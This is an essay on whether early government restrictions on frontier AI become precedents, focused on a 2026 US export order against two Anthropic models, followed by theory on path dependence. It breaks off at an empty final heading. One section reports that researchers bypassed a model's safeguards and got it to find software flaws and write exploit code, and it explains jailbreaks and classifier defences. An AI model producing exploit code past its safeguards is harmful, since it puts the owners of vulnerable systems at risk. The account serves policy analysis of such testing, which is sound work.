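# Do early government restrictions on frontier AI set lasting precedents?

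## What is a frontier AI model, and how can a government restrict access to one?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to block foreign nationals from using two of its newest models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone until the department lifted the restriction eighteen days later. Within a week, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives wrote to the department, concerned that its action could set a significant new precedent for AI regulation, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). Do such early restrictions shape how democratic states later regulate powerful AI, and if so, how?

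### What makes a model "frontier"

A frontier AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a program adjusts the weights until the model gives useful responses to text, images or computer code. When someone uses the trained model, a computer runs the new input through these weights. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) defines frontier models as the most advanced foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on large datasets and used in many applications.

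Whether a model is at the frontier depends on what other models exist, so a frontier model this year may be unremarkable next year even if its weights don't change. A rule therefore needs some other criterion. One option is a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which the rule applies. The US government instead chose a capability test in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. Under the order, a "covered frontier model" is one whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold on a classified benchmark. The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this leaves the final decision with an intelligence agency rather than a civilian regulator. Officials may share results with developers,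 but the public cannot see the threshold.

### How people reach a model

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it, retrain it for a new purpose or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, treats open weights as appropriate for deliberately limited educational models but rules out public download for frontier models. Developers could still monitor, throttle, revoke, patch and retire a frontier model after release.

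When a company keeps its model's weights private, customers use the model remotely through a website, an app, or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the developer's servers. Customers usually pay for the API by use. They receive only the model's answers, while the weights stay on the servers. Remote use is often indirect. Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a sales platform, coding tool or autonomous agent may send requests to a model even if no employee has ever logged in to it. A developer can quickly cut off all remote access, but blocking only some people is harder because one corporate account may serve staff of many nationalities. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic said it disabled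 Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide because it could not block only foreign persons at short notice.

The developer's staff have the closest access. Engineers and researchers may handle the weights, the training code and versions of the model that the public never sees. A restriction by nationality can therefore apply to employees, as the June directive did to Anthropic's foreign staff. Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous capabilities, fall between staff and customers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) grades their access from "black-box" through "grey-box" to "white-box". With black-box access, the tester sends requests and reads the answers, much as a customer would. With white-box access, the tester can examine the model's internal workings and receives comprehensive information about it.

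### Safeguards and safeguard bypasses

Developers add safeguards to stop a model from helping with certain tasks, such as breaking into computers. They train it to decline some requests, run automated filters over its inputs and outputs, and watch accounts for signs of misuse. These safeguards don't remove the model's underlying ability. For example, Anthropic's two restricted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are the same model underneath, according to lawyers at Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with a full set of safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which lacks some of them, to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure.

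A safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden capabilities, from non-universal ones, which extract some information in specific circumstances. According to Anthropic, government and private testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The company still thinks someone will probably find one eventually, and suspects that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant. It therefore uses "defence in depth", trying to keep each bypass either narrow or very expensive to produce. As part of this approach, it also monitors use and keeps customer data for 30 days to catch attacks that succeed.

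Anthropic had an interest in presenting bypasses as unavoidable, since it was objecting to an order that it believed was based on one. But independent testing supports the general point. According to the Congressional Research Service, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that safeguards were improving but that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. If every model has some weakness, a government cannot decide which one to restrict based only on whether a bypass exists. Officials have to judge how much the bypass lets users do and whether they could already do the same with other models on the market.

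### Where a government can intervene

Governments can act at several points between the factory that makes the chips and the person who types a request.

The earliest point at which a government can restrict access is the sale of chips, because training and running frontier models takes large numbers of specialised processors. A government can limit who buys them, and it can later relax that limit. In January 2026, US licensing reopened a route for the chip designer Nvidia to sell its H200 processor to China, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes.

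A government can also control a model's weights. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export certain model weights. According to Mayer Brown's lawyers, the Trump administration adopted a policy of not enforcing the rule. But BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an official text, still included a provision on AI model weights in August 2026. The provision covers weights that a developer produces abroad in a facility that runs on certain controlled chips.

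The June directive applied to remote access. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes it as stretching laws on the transfer of sensitive technology to cover the mere use of a model, and lawyers dispute whether remote use counts as an export.

A government can also restrict access by delaying a model's release. The executive order of 2 June provides for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. These partners are organisations that may use a model before or instead of the general public. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance, so any delay under the framework depends, at least formally, on the developer's agreement.

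Officials may also influence who gets access. Under the same framework, developers and the government choose trusted partners together. The Commerce Department went further on 26 June, when it exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but kept it for Fable 5.

Finally, a government is a large customer. On 27 February 2026, after a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The General Services Administration, which runs government-wide purchasing contracts, announced it was removing Anthropic from them, then restored it after a court injunction in March. The direct loss of business was small. The Congressional Research Service compares a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million with company revenue running at more than $47 billion a year by May. The Defense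 Secretary put greater pressure on Anthropic by announcing that military contractors must also stop dealing with it.

These measures differ in how easily a government can reverse them. A ban cannot recover copies of a model's weights once the developer has published them, so a control on weights has to come before publication. A government can suspend remote access and restore it within days, which makes suspension suit officials who are alarmed but unsure of their facts, and also makes it the easiest measure to use again.

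### How a dual-use export control works

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls its export under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These controls require exporters to get a government licence before an item or piece of knowledge goes to a foreign country or person, and they rarely ban exports outright.

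An exporter first checks whether the regulations cover the item. They cover everything physically in the United States, all items of US origin wherever they are, and some foreign-made goods that have enough American content or were made with American technology. They generally exclude published information and software, which would seem to exclude openly published weights. An item covered by the regulations does not necessarily need a licence. That depends on the transaction. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists a series of questions for deciding, four of them central: what is the item, where is it going, who will receive it, and what will they do with it?

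The exporter first looks up the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and one or more reasons for control. For example, code 6A007 covers instruments for measuring gravity, which are controlled for national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism reasons. The exporter then checks the destination on the Country Chart, a table that sets countries against reasons for control. An X in the relevant cell means that the exporter needs a licence unless a standing exception applies. Items that come under the regulations but have no entry on the list are labelled EAR99.

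Restrictions based on the end user (the final recipient) or the end use can override all of this, even for EAR99 items. Under section 744.22 of the regulations, an exporter needs a licence for any item it knows is intended for military intelligence in China, Russia and certain other countries. BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial.

One feature of the system that matters especially for AI is the deemed export. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code (the human-readable form of a program) to a Canadian engineer in the same office, the regulations treat that as an export to Canada, even though nothing has crossed a border. The definition excludes object code, the form that a machine runs. "Release" includes spoken or written exchanges and letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology.

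The other is the is-informed letter, in which BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for specific transactions, without publishing a rule for everyone. According to BIS guidance to industry (2024), each letter specifies the items or activities it covers, how to apply for a licence, and the policy officials will use to review applications. A company that ignores the letter faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as one that breaks any other licence requirement. A letter can take effect immediately, and under a rule BIS published in the *Federal Register* (2008), an exporter that receives one must halt even goods already in transit until it has a licence. The June directive was an is-informed letter. This type of letter suits emergencies because BIS doesn't first have to draft a definition that fits a whole industry, but it leaves other companies unsure what requirements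 apply to them.

### The US bodies involved

Responsibility for frontier models is spread across several parts of the US government, most of which have tasks under the executive order of 2 June:

- BIS licenses exports of dual-use goods, software and technology.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals-intelligence agency, designates covered frontier models through its director.
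- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps to protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.
- The Treasury Department leads the creation of a clearinghouse for finding and patching software vulnerabilities.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards body, has a consultative role in the framework for releasing models.
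- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office within NIST that tests AI models in cooperation with developers, does not appear by name in the order.
- The National Cyber Director, the president's adviser on cybersecurity policy, is among the officials whom the NSA's director consults on designations.

### Three senses of "precedent"

A government action can set a precedent in one sense without setting one in another. For example, an order that officials withdraw before any judge rules on it leaves no case law, but a later official may still use the same kind of order. All three senses below can lead to path dependence, where early choices make some later choices easier and others harder.

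A legal precedent is a court ruling or settled reading of a statute that later courts and agencies follow or must distinguish from their own case. On 25 September 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk under one procurement statute. Lawyers in the next dispute over that statute will have to address the ruling.

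A practice precedent is an official action that officials repeat because someone did it before. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) reports that BIS sent is-informed letters to chip companies in 2022, ahead of a published rule on exports to China. BIS sent one to Nvidia in 2025, according to a law firm's overview on Mondaq, and the Commerce Department used the same kind of letter for Anthropic in 2026. Repetition alone does not prove that the earlier letters caused the later ones, since officials facing similar problems might have chosen the same tool anyway.

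A template precedent is a definition, number or procedure that drafters copy from an earlier rule into a later one. The export regulations allow BIS to inform a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence. BIS's separate rules on internet-connected vehicles use the same phrase in a section titled *"Is-Informed" Notices*, which applies to manufacturers and hardware importers.

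## What happened to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026?

Anthropic was the first to restrict its Mythos models, two months before the US government acted. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it would not release it to the public. Anthropic warned that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe", a warning that Albergotti (2026) recalled in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* on the night of the June directive.

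Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. They included Apple and Nvidia, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, and the programme aimed to help them strengthen their software against attacks that use AI. By early June Anthropic had extended it to organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic chose the partners itself, and no law required it to hold the model back.

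Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes US officials' concern about Anthropic partners with close links to China, reportedly a reference to a South Korean telecommunications provider. This is probably the "global telecom company" in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had always worked with the government on widening access to Mythos, and that it revoked this customer's access without being threatened with export controls. If that is right, officials had influenced who could use the model before they issued any order.

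News reports often call both the April model and its June successor "Mythos". The June directive named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said its other models would stay available.

### The launch and the Amazon report

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a model of this class. It now believed it had built some that were. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved staff from other teams in the month before launch and doubled the number of people working on safeguards.

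Much of the protection came from classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block the ones that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past the classifiers would usually still reach only harmless material. The company calls this a safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. As a result, the classifiers also blocked a lot of ordinary work.

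Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic tested it with the government and received approval to release it, a person close to the company told Reuters (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters report carried by Dawn, 2026). The claim rests on that one unnamed source. Anthropic's own statement of 12 June mentions joint testing of the safeguards but no approval.

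Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government. Amazon was a Glasswing partner and sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Officials at first referred only to a trusted partner. CNN learned that it was Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*), and Anthropic later confirmed this. With the bypass, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit the flaw.

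### The order of 12 June

Most public information about the hours before the order comes from unnamed people on both sides. Digital Today, summarising an account in Politico, describes three calls between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and about six senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Amodei argued that the bypass depended on one specific method and posed no serious threat. The administration had asked the NSA to review Amazon's findings and considered the evidence sufficient, and Bessent told Amodei, "You're making the wrong decision."

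Each side blamed the other for the breakdown. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of pleading with the company to cooperate. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had refused at the outset to do anything because it did not consider the bypass a real issue. The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the matter. Both accounts could be partly true, since Anthropic could have disputed how serious the flaw was and still offered to work on it. There is no public record of what Anthropic offered that afternoon.

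The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. Lutnick told Anthropic that "until further notice" it must apply for an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model, including deemed exports. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report on the text. The order took effect at once. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply.

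The licence requirement covered foreign nationals everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulations' definition of the term excludes US citizens and lawful residents but includes organisations incorporated abroad. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to serve a hospital in France, and to let an engineer on a temporary visa use the models at its own offices.

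Two news agencies saw the letter and described its reasoning differently. Reuters reported that Lutnick cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Lutnick apparently named a danger without giving evidence for it. According to the essay in the Harvard Law Review, he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic had to infer that the bypass had prompted the letter.

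As written, the order let Anthropic keep serving Americans. But the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer that evening. The export control therefore also took a commercial product off the US market. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have been able to set up identity checks and keep some domestic users connected.

The public learned of the order from Anthropic. A US official confirmed the next day that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter's text stayed secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

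### Two weeks of talks

Anthropic complied and sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend to negotiate. They met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June, with Cairncross present, but reached no deal that day. Officials still believed that users could disable some of the model's safeguards, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude*, a news report citing three people briefed on the matter.

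On Sunday 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed Anthropic in an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions. The signatories, who later numbered more than one hundred, included security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe. They argued that Fable 5 was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws in code, a phrase quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic's conflict with Washington complicates its IPO*. Network defenders are well placed to say what they already do with other models, but they were giving a professional opinion of Fable 5, not testing what Amazon had found.

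The argument was also awkward for Anthropic, which had said in April that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release. Now its defenders were telling the White House that a closely related model was nothing special. Albergotti thought the company would have to accept some responsibility for any overreaction, because it had lobbied harder than anyone for the government to take AI dangers seriously. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, backed the order.

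Pressure to settle grew. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation near $1 trillion while one of its main products was off the market. On 18 June the four House members sent Lutnick their questions. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. According to a Mayer Brown article on Mondaq, the company argued, among other things, that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority under the statute.

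### The partial exemption of 26 June

Two weeks after the order, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". He had decided that the safeguards were good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. An annex to the letter listed the partners. Semafor reported that they were more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to these organisations, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees.

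The original order still applied to everyone else and to Fable 5. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, therefore came back before Fable 5, which has the full set. That makes some sense as risk management, because officials can vet a hundred institutions but not the general public. Oddly, under the letter's wording, Anthropic could now let its foreign engineers work with Mythos 5 freely but still needed a licence to give them Fable 5.

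Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed and to alter the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter also recorded that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, but did not explain what that meant. Approved organisations had no assurance that they would stay on the list, and there were no published criteria for joining it.

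### The end of the controls, and what Anthropic promised

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on Tuesday 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as writing on X that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn." Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Accounts of the episode differ on its length because the licence requirement lasted eighteen days, while the public went without the model for nineteen.

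According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick, a Cabinet secretary, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". He was describing a commercial model's return as something the government had approved, even though the executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory approval of new models.

In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed in return to look actively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council. Under the terms, Mythos 5 would stay with approved US organisations. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad. In practice, the government kept a say over who could use Mythos 5,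 even though it had removed the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

Anthropic also published four commitments of its own:

- **Early access.** For models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, designated government partners can test both the model and its safeguards before broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them.
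- **Information about misuse.** The company will investigate significant bypasses quickly, notify the government, and share its new safeguards for independent testing. Officials will also see its reports on threats before publication.
- **Joint research.** Anthropic will set up teams to work on government priorities and provide computing power for government tests.
- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

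Some of the commitments continued work that Anthropic had done with US agencies for nearly two years. They let officials examine a model earlier and more closely, but not block its release. They have no end date and no penalty. Anthropic hoped they would become the basis for industry-wide rules, and even "the beginnings of a template" for international coordination. If later rules copy them, they will be a template precedent that came from a private negotiation.

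The company also trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### How strong was the evidence?

Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass had revealed no unusual capability. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones could also identify them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also found that every model it tried could reproduce the single demonstration of an exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small and cheap models.

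If these results are accurate, they weaken the case for restricting Fable 5 in particular, since an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself while it had a great deal of money at stake. It also first mentioned the exploit code on 30 June, after describing "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" in its 12 June statement.

Administration officials, however, maintained that the bypass "unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities", in the words of Fortune (2026). Anthropic's description of the underlying model helps explain their concern. The company claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. On that view, the bypass mattered because it could later give users access to dangerous capabilities, even if its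 first results were trivial.

So the two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic's comparison shows how little the Amazon researchers obtained, but not how much a determined attacker could obtain by pushing the same method further. Anthropic says the method got past its classifiers only for routine defensive tasks, which they block as a precaution. It adds that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's own testing office, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That opinion would damage the government's case, because the old safeguards were the ones in place on 12 June, but the report of it comes from Anthropic.

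Outsiders had little other information. The government disclosed no specific threat, and neither Amazon's report nor the NSA's review of it became public. Early in the dispute, Just Security, an online law and policy journal, noted that the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. Even after the partial exemption, Axios wrote that it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had addressed the concerns. Anthropic had only slightly more information. It said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order.

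The government's internal process was also limited. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Officials from several agencies had joined the calls with Amodei, and the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings. The controls therefore received some scrutiny, but not through a procedure in which each agency has to examine a proposed control and record its objections.

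Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to measure how serious a bypass is, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A common scale would give officials firmer grounds for acting than a phone call. But it would also favour Anthropic's side of the June dispute, because a bypass scores low on the first measure if weaker models can do the same thing. A government that wants to use such a scale would have reason to decide for itself how much each measure counts.

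### Who lost access, and for how long

The clearest effects of the order are lengths of time, and they differ a good deal between groups.

| Group | Model | Restriction ended | Days from 12 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of Anthropic's own services | Fable 5 | 1 July | 19 |
| Approved US institutions | Mythos 5 | 26 June at the earliest | 14 or more |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Mythos 5 | 26 June | 14 |
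| Anthropic's foreign staff | Fable 5 | 30 June | 18 |
| Other Glasswing partners, including those abroad | Mythos 5 | Still in talks on 30 June | More than 18 |

For most customers, the loss was more an inconvenience than an emergency, because Anthropic's older models kept running. Subscribers had expected to try Fable 5 without spending usage credits until 22 June, but they got three days. When the model returned, Anthropic offered a new introductory period until 7 July. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait for Anthropic to reconnect those too.

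Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The model had been out for three days, and Anthropic did not distinguish in the statement between people who had used it and people who only had access to it.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies with foreign users to trace which staff, business units and countries had been able to access the two models, either directly or through other suppliers' software. It warned that companies would still need this review if they switched to another model. Before switching, a company might also have to check its promises to customers, its data-handling rules and any regulations for its sector.

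Allied governments and companies had fewer options. Axios reported that the loss had "stunted" the cyber capabilities of US allies, but did not quantify the damage. European officials complained that they now depended on decisions made in Washington. The exemption of 26 June did not help them, because every institution on the list was American. Some allied users had joined Glasswing to find flaws in their own systems, and they lost that tool during the shutdown because of an order meant to keep it from hostile intelligence services.

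Anthropic's foreign employees lost the right to use models that some of them had presumably helped build. Albergotti noted that many employees at Anthropic and the other leading developers are foreign nationals. He argued that if the government applied the same rule across the industry, it might become illegal for these companies to develop frontier models with their current teams.

Anthropic's share prospectus lists the June shutdown among government actions that could hurt its business, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company warns investors that similar actions could follow and could damage its reputation with customers, partners and employees, whatever their outcome.

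## How can one early decision bind later governments?

Anthropic's warning to investors assumes that a government that has restricted a model once may do it again. No law obliges the next Commerce Secretary to repeat what Lutnick did in June, and officials often ignore their predecessors' decisions. But an early decision can make it more expensive to choose differently later, create groups that defend it, or be the first option officials think of in the next crisis. Economists and political scientists have studied these effects for decades, mostly in older fields such as pensions, transport and energy.

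### Increasing returns

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) defines path dependence as a process in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely, because the benefits of staying on the path grow compared with those of leaving it. Economists call this increasing returns. People often use "path dependence" more loosely, to mean only that history matters.

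Pierson took the idea from W. Brian Arthur, an economist who studied how one technology can beat a rival that might have been better in the long run. Arthur identified four conditions that make this likely, and all of them can apply to regulation. The first is high set-up costs, since once a government has paid for a licensing office, each further licence is cheap. The second is learning, as officials and company lawyers become skilled at using the existing system. The third is coordination, because a rule is more convenient for an exporter when its suppliers and foreign partners follow the same one. The fourth is expectations. If companies believe that a certain kind of licence will become standard, they prepare for it, which makes it easier for the government to adopt.

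Pierson argues that it is harder to change course in politics than in a market. An exporter unhappy with a licensing authority can't switch to another, as a customer could switch suppliers. Voters and officials struggle to tell which policy caused which result, so mistakes can go uncorrected for years. The people who write rules often make them hard to repeal, because they expect their opponents to hold power one day. Politicians also face the downsides of a change immediately, while the benefits may arrive after they have left office. When an adviser raised the long-term finances of the US public pension system in 1981, President Reagan's budget director reportedly declined to spend political capital on what would be "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

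Pierson concedes in a footnote that governments have one advantage over markets, because they can order everyone to switch at the same time. He gives the example of Britain's move to the metric system, but he thinks this worked because switching was fairly cheap and the main difficulty was getting people to do it together.

### The Pólya urn

Pierson explains increasing returns with a thought experiment named after the mathematician George Pólya. An urn holds one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If red stands for "restrict" and white for "leave alone", each decision makes another of the same kind more likely.

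Before the first draw, the expected long-run share of red is 1/2. If the first ball is red, the urn holds two red balls and one white, and the expected long-run share rises to 2/3. Later draws will move the actual share up or down, but these changes average to zero. For example, the second draw has a 2/3 chance of being red, which raises the share to 3/4, and a 1/3 chance of being white, which lowers it to 1/2. The average is (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3, and the same reasoning applies to every later draw.

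If there are instead ten red balls and ten white at the start, a first red draw leaves eleven red balls out of twenty-one, so the expected share of red rises only from 1/2 to 11/21, or about 52%. The first draw also has much less influence on which colour ends up in the majority.

| Balls at the start | Expected long-run red share after a first red draw | Chance that red ends up in the majority |
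|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 white | 66.7% | 75% |
| 10 red, 10 white | 52.4% | 59% |
| 100 red, 100 white | 50.2% | 53% |

An early decision matters most when few similar decisions came before it. For the June directive, that depends on which earlier decisions count as similar. The Commerce Department had sent companies is-informed letters for years, so one more letter changed little. But few, if any, earlier decisions had restricted remote use of a commercial AI model, so the directive matters more as a precedent on that question.

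The urn is a poor model of government in some respects. Nobody takes balls out of it, but a legislature can repeal a rule, a court can strike it down, and an election can replace the person who is drawing. Every ball also counts equally, although a Supreme Court ruling carries more weight than a letter to one company. Finally, the urn models only imitation, while some policies provoke a reaction against them. If each draw added a ball of the *other* colour, the share would drift back towards one half whatever happened first.

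### What a rule leaves behind

Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the ways a policy changes later politics. Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, sorts these effects by whom they act on, starting with organised groups. After Congress made pensions for American Civil War veterans more generous, the veterans organised to demand still more. Sweden's government let trade unions run unemployment funds, which gave workers a strong reason to join a union and helped the unions grow. A licensing system for AI models could create similar supporters, such as approved companies that value their head start and consultants who sell advice on compliance.

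An early restriction could also create opponents, and one that affects a whole industry may strengthen the coalition against it. After Congress passed regulations in the early 1970s that covered many industries at once, American companies that had lobbied separately began to organise together.

Policies also shape what government departments can do. During the Depression of the 1930s, Sweden already had an administration for public works and used it to create jobs. Britain had built its administration around unemployment insurance, and found it much easier to extend benefits than to start public works. By the same reasoning, a government that has a large export-licensing bureau but no AI regulator will probably use export licensing when it wants to act quickly on an AI model.

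Ordinary people make plans around policies too, and those plans can be very hard to undo. Since 1939, American workers have paid for the pensions of people who have already retired. A switch to private pensions would force one generation to pay twice, once for its parents and once for itself. Reagan could not overcome that problem. Margaret Thatcher moved Britain towards private pensions at about the same time, and Pierson thinks she succeeded partly because Britain's earnings-related scheme was too new to have matured.

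Finally, officials learn from existing policies and often reuse them, which is how a template precedent arises. Hugh Heclo, who studied the British and Swedish welfare states, found that once governments had adopted social insurance for one risk, policymakers came to see it as the natural answer to others. But officials can also learn what to avoid. Reformers in both countries wanted above all to get away from the old poor law, the harsh earlier system of relief.

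Pierson suggests that this kind of learning matters most when few people make the decision and the subject is technical. Restrictions on frontier models fit both conditions, because about six senior officials took part in the calls before the June directive and much of the argument concerned software flaws. But Pierson also points out that most research on policy feedback consists of persuasive examples and does little to show how often the effect occurs. He notes that a study of how Keynesian economics spread across several countries found that past policy played only a limited role.

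### Critical junctures

Some early decisions matter more than others. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a critical juncture as a relatively short period when people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a particular outcome. During these periods, the normal constraints on leaders loosen and they have more options, but their choices limit the options of later leaders.

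Capoccia and Kelemen give power a larger role than Arthur does. Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers gradually settle on one side of the road, perhaps because of where a dog happened to run. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that in much of Europe, politicians decided the matter. Paris adopted an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across the continent. Capoccia and Kelemen therefore advise researchers to identify who had the power to choose and which alternatives they seriously considered.

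A period can be critical for one institution and not for another. The events of June might matter a great deal for how the Commerce Department treats AI models and very little for how Congress does. A critical juncture also does not have to end in change. Leaders may come close to a new arrangement and then restore the old one. A historian who studies only cases that ended in change will overestimate how often crises produce it.

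Capoccia and Kelemen also propose a way to compare claims about which moment was decisive. They ask how much a decision raised the probability of the eventual outcome, how close to certain it made that outcome, and how long the effects lasted compared with the juncture itself. A choice that raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.6 years before the outcome can be more critical than one that raised it from 0.9 to 0.95 a few hours before. Nobody can measure such probabilities precisely, and Capoccia and Kelemen don't expect historians to calculate scores. But their comparison of durations is relevant here, because by early October 2026 little more than three months had passed since the Commerce Department withdrew its controls on Anthropic's models. That is too short a time to show that June was a critical juncture.

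### The ratchet of emergency powers

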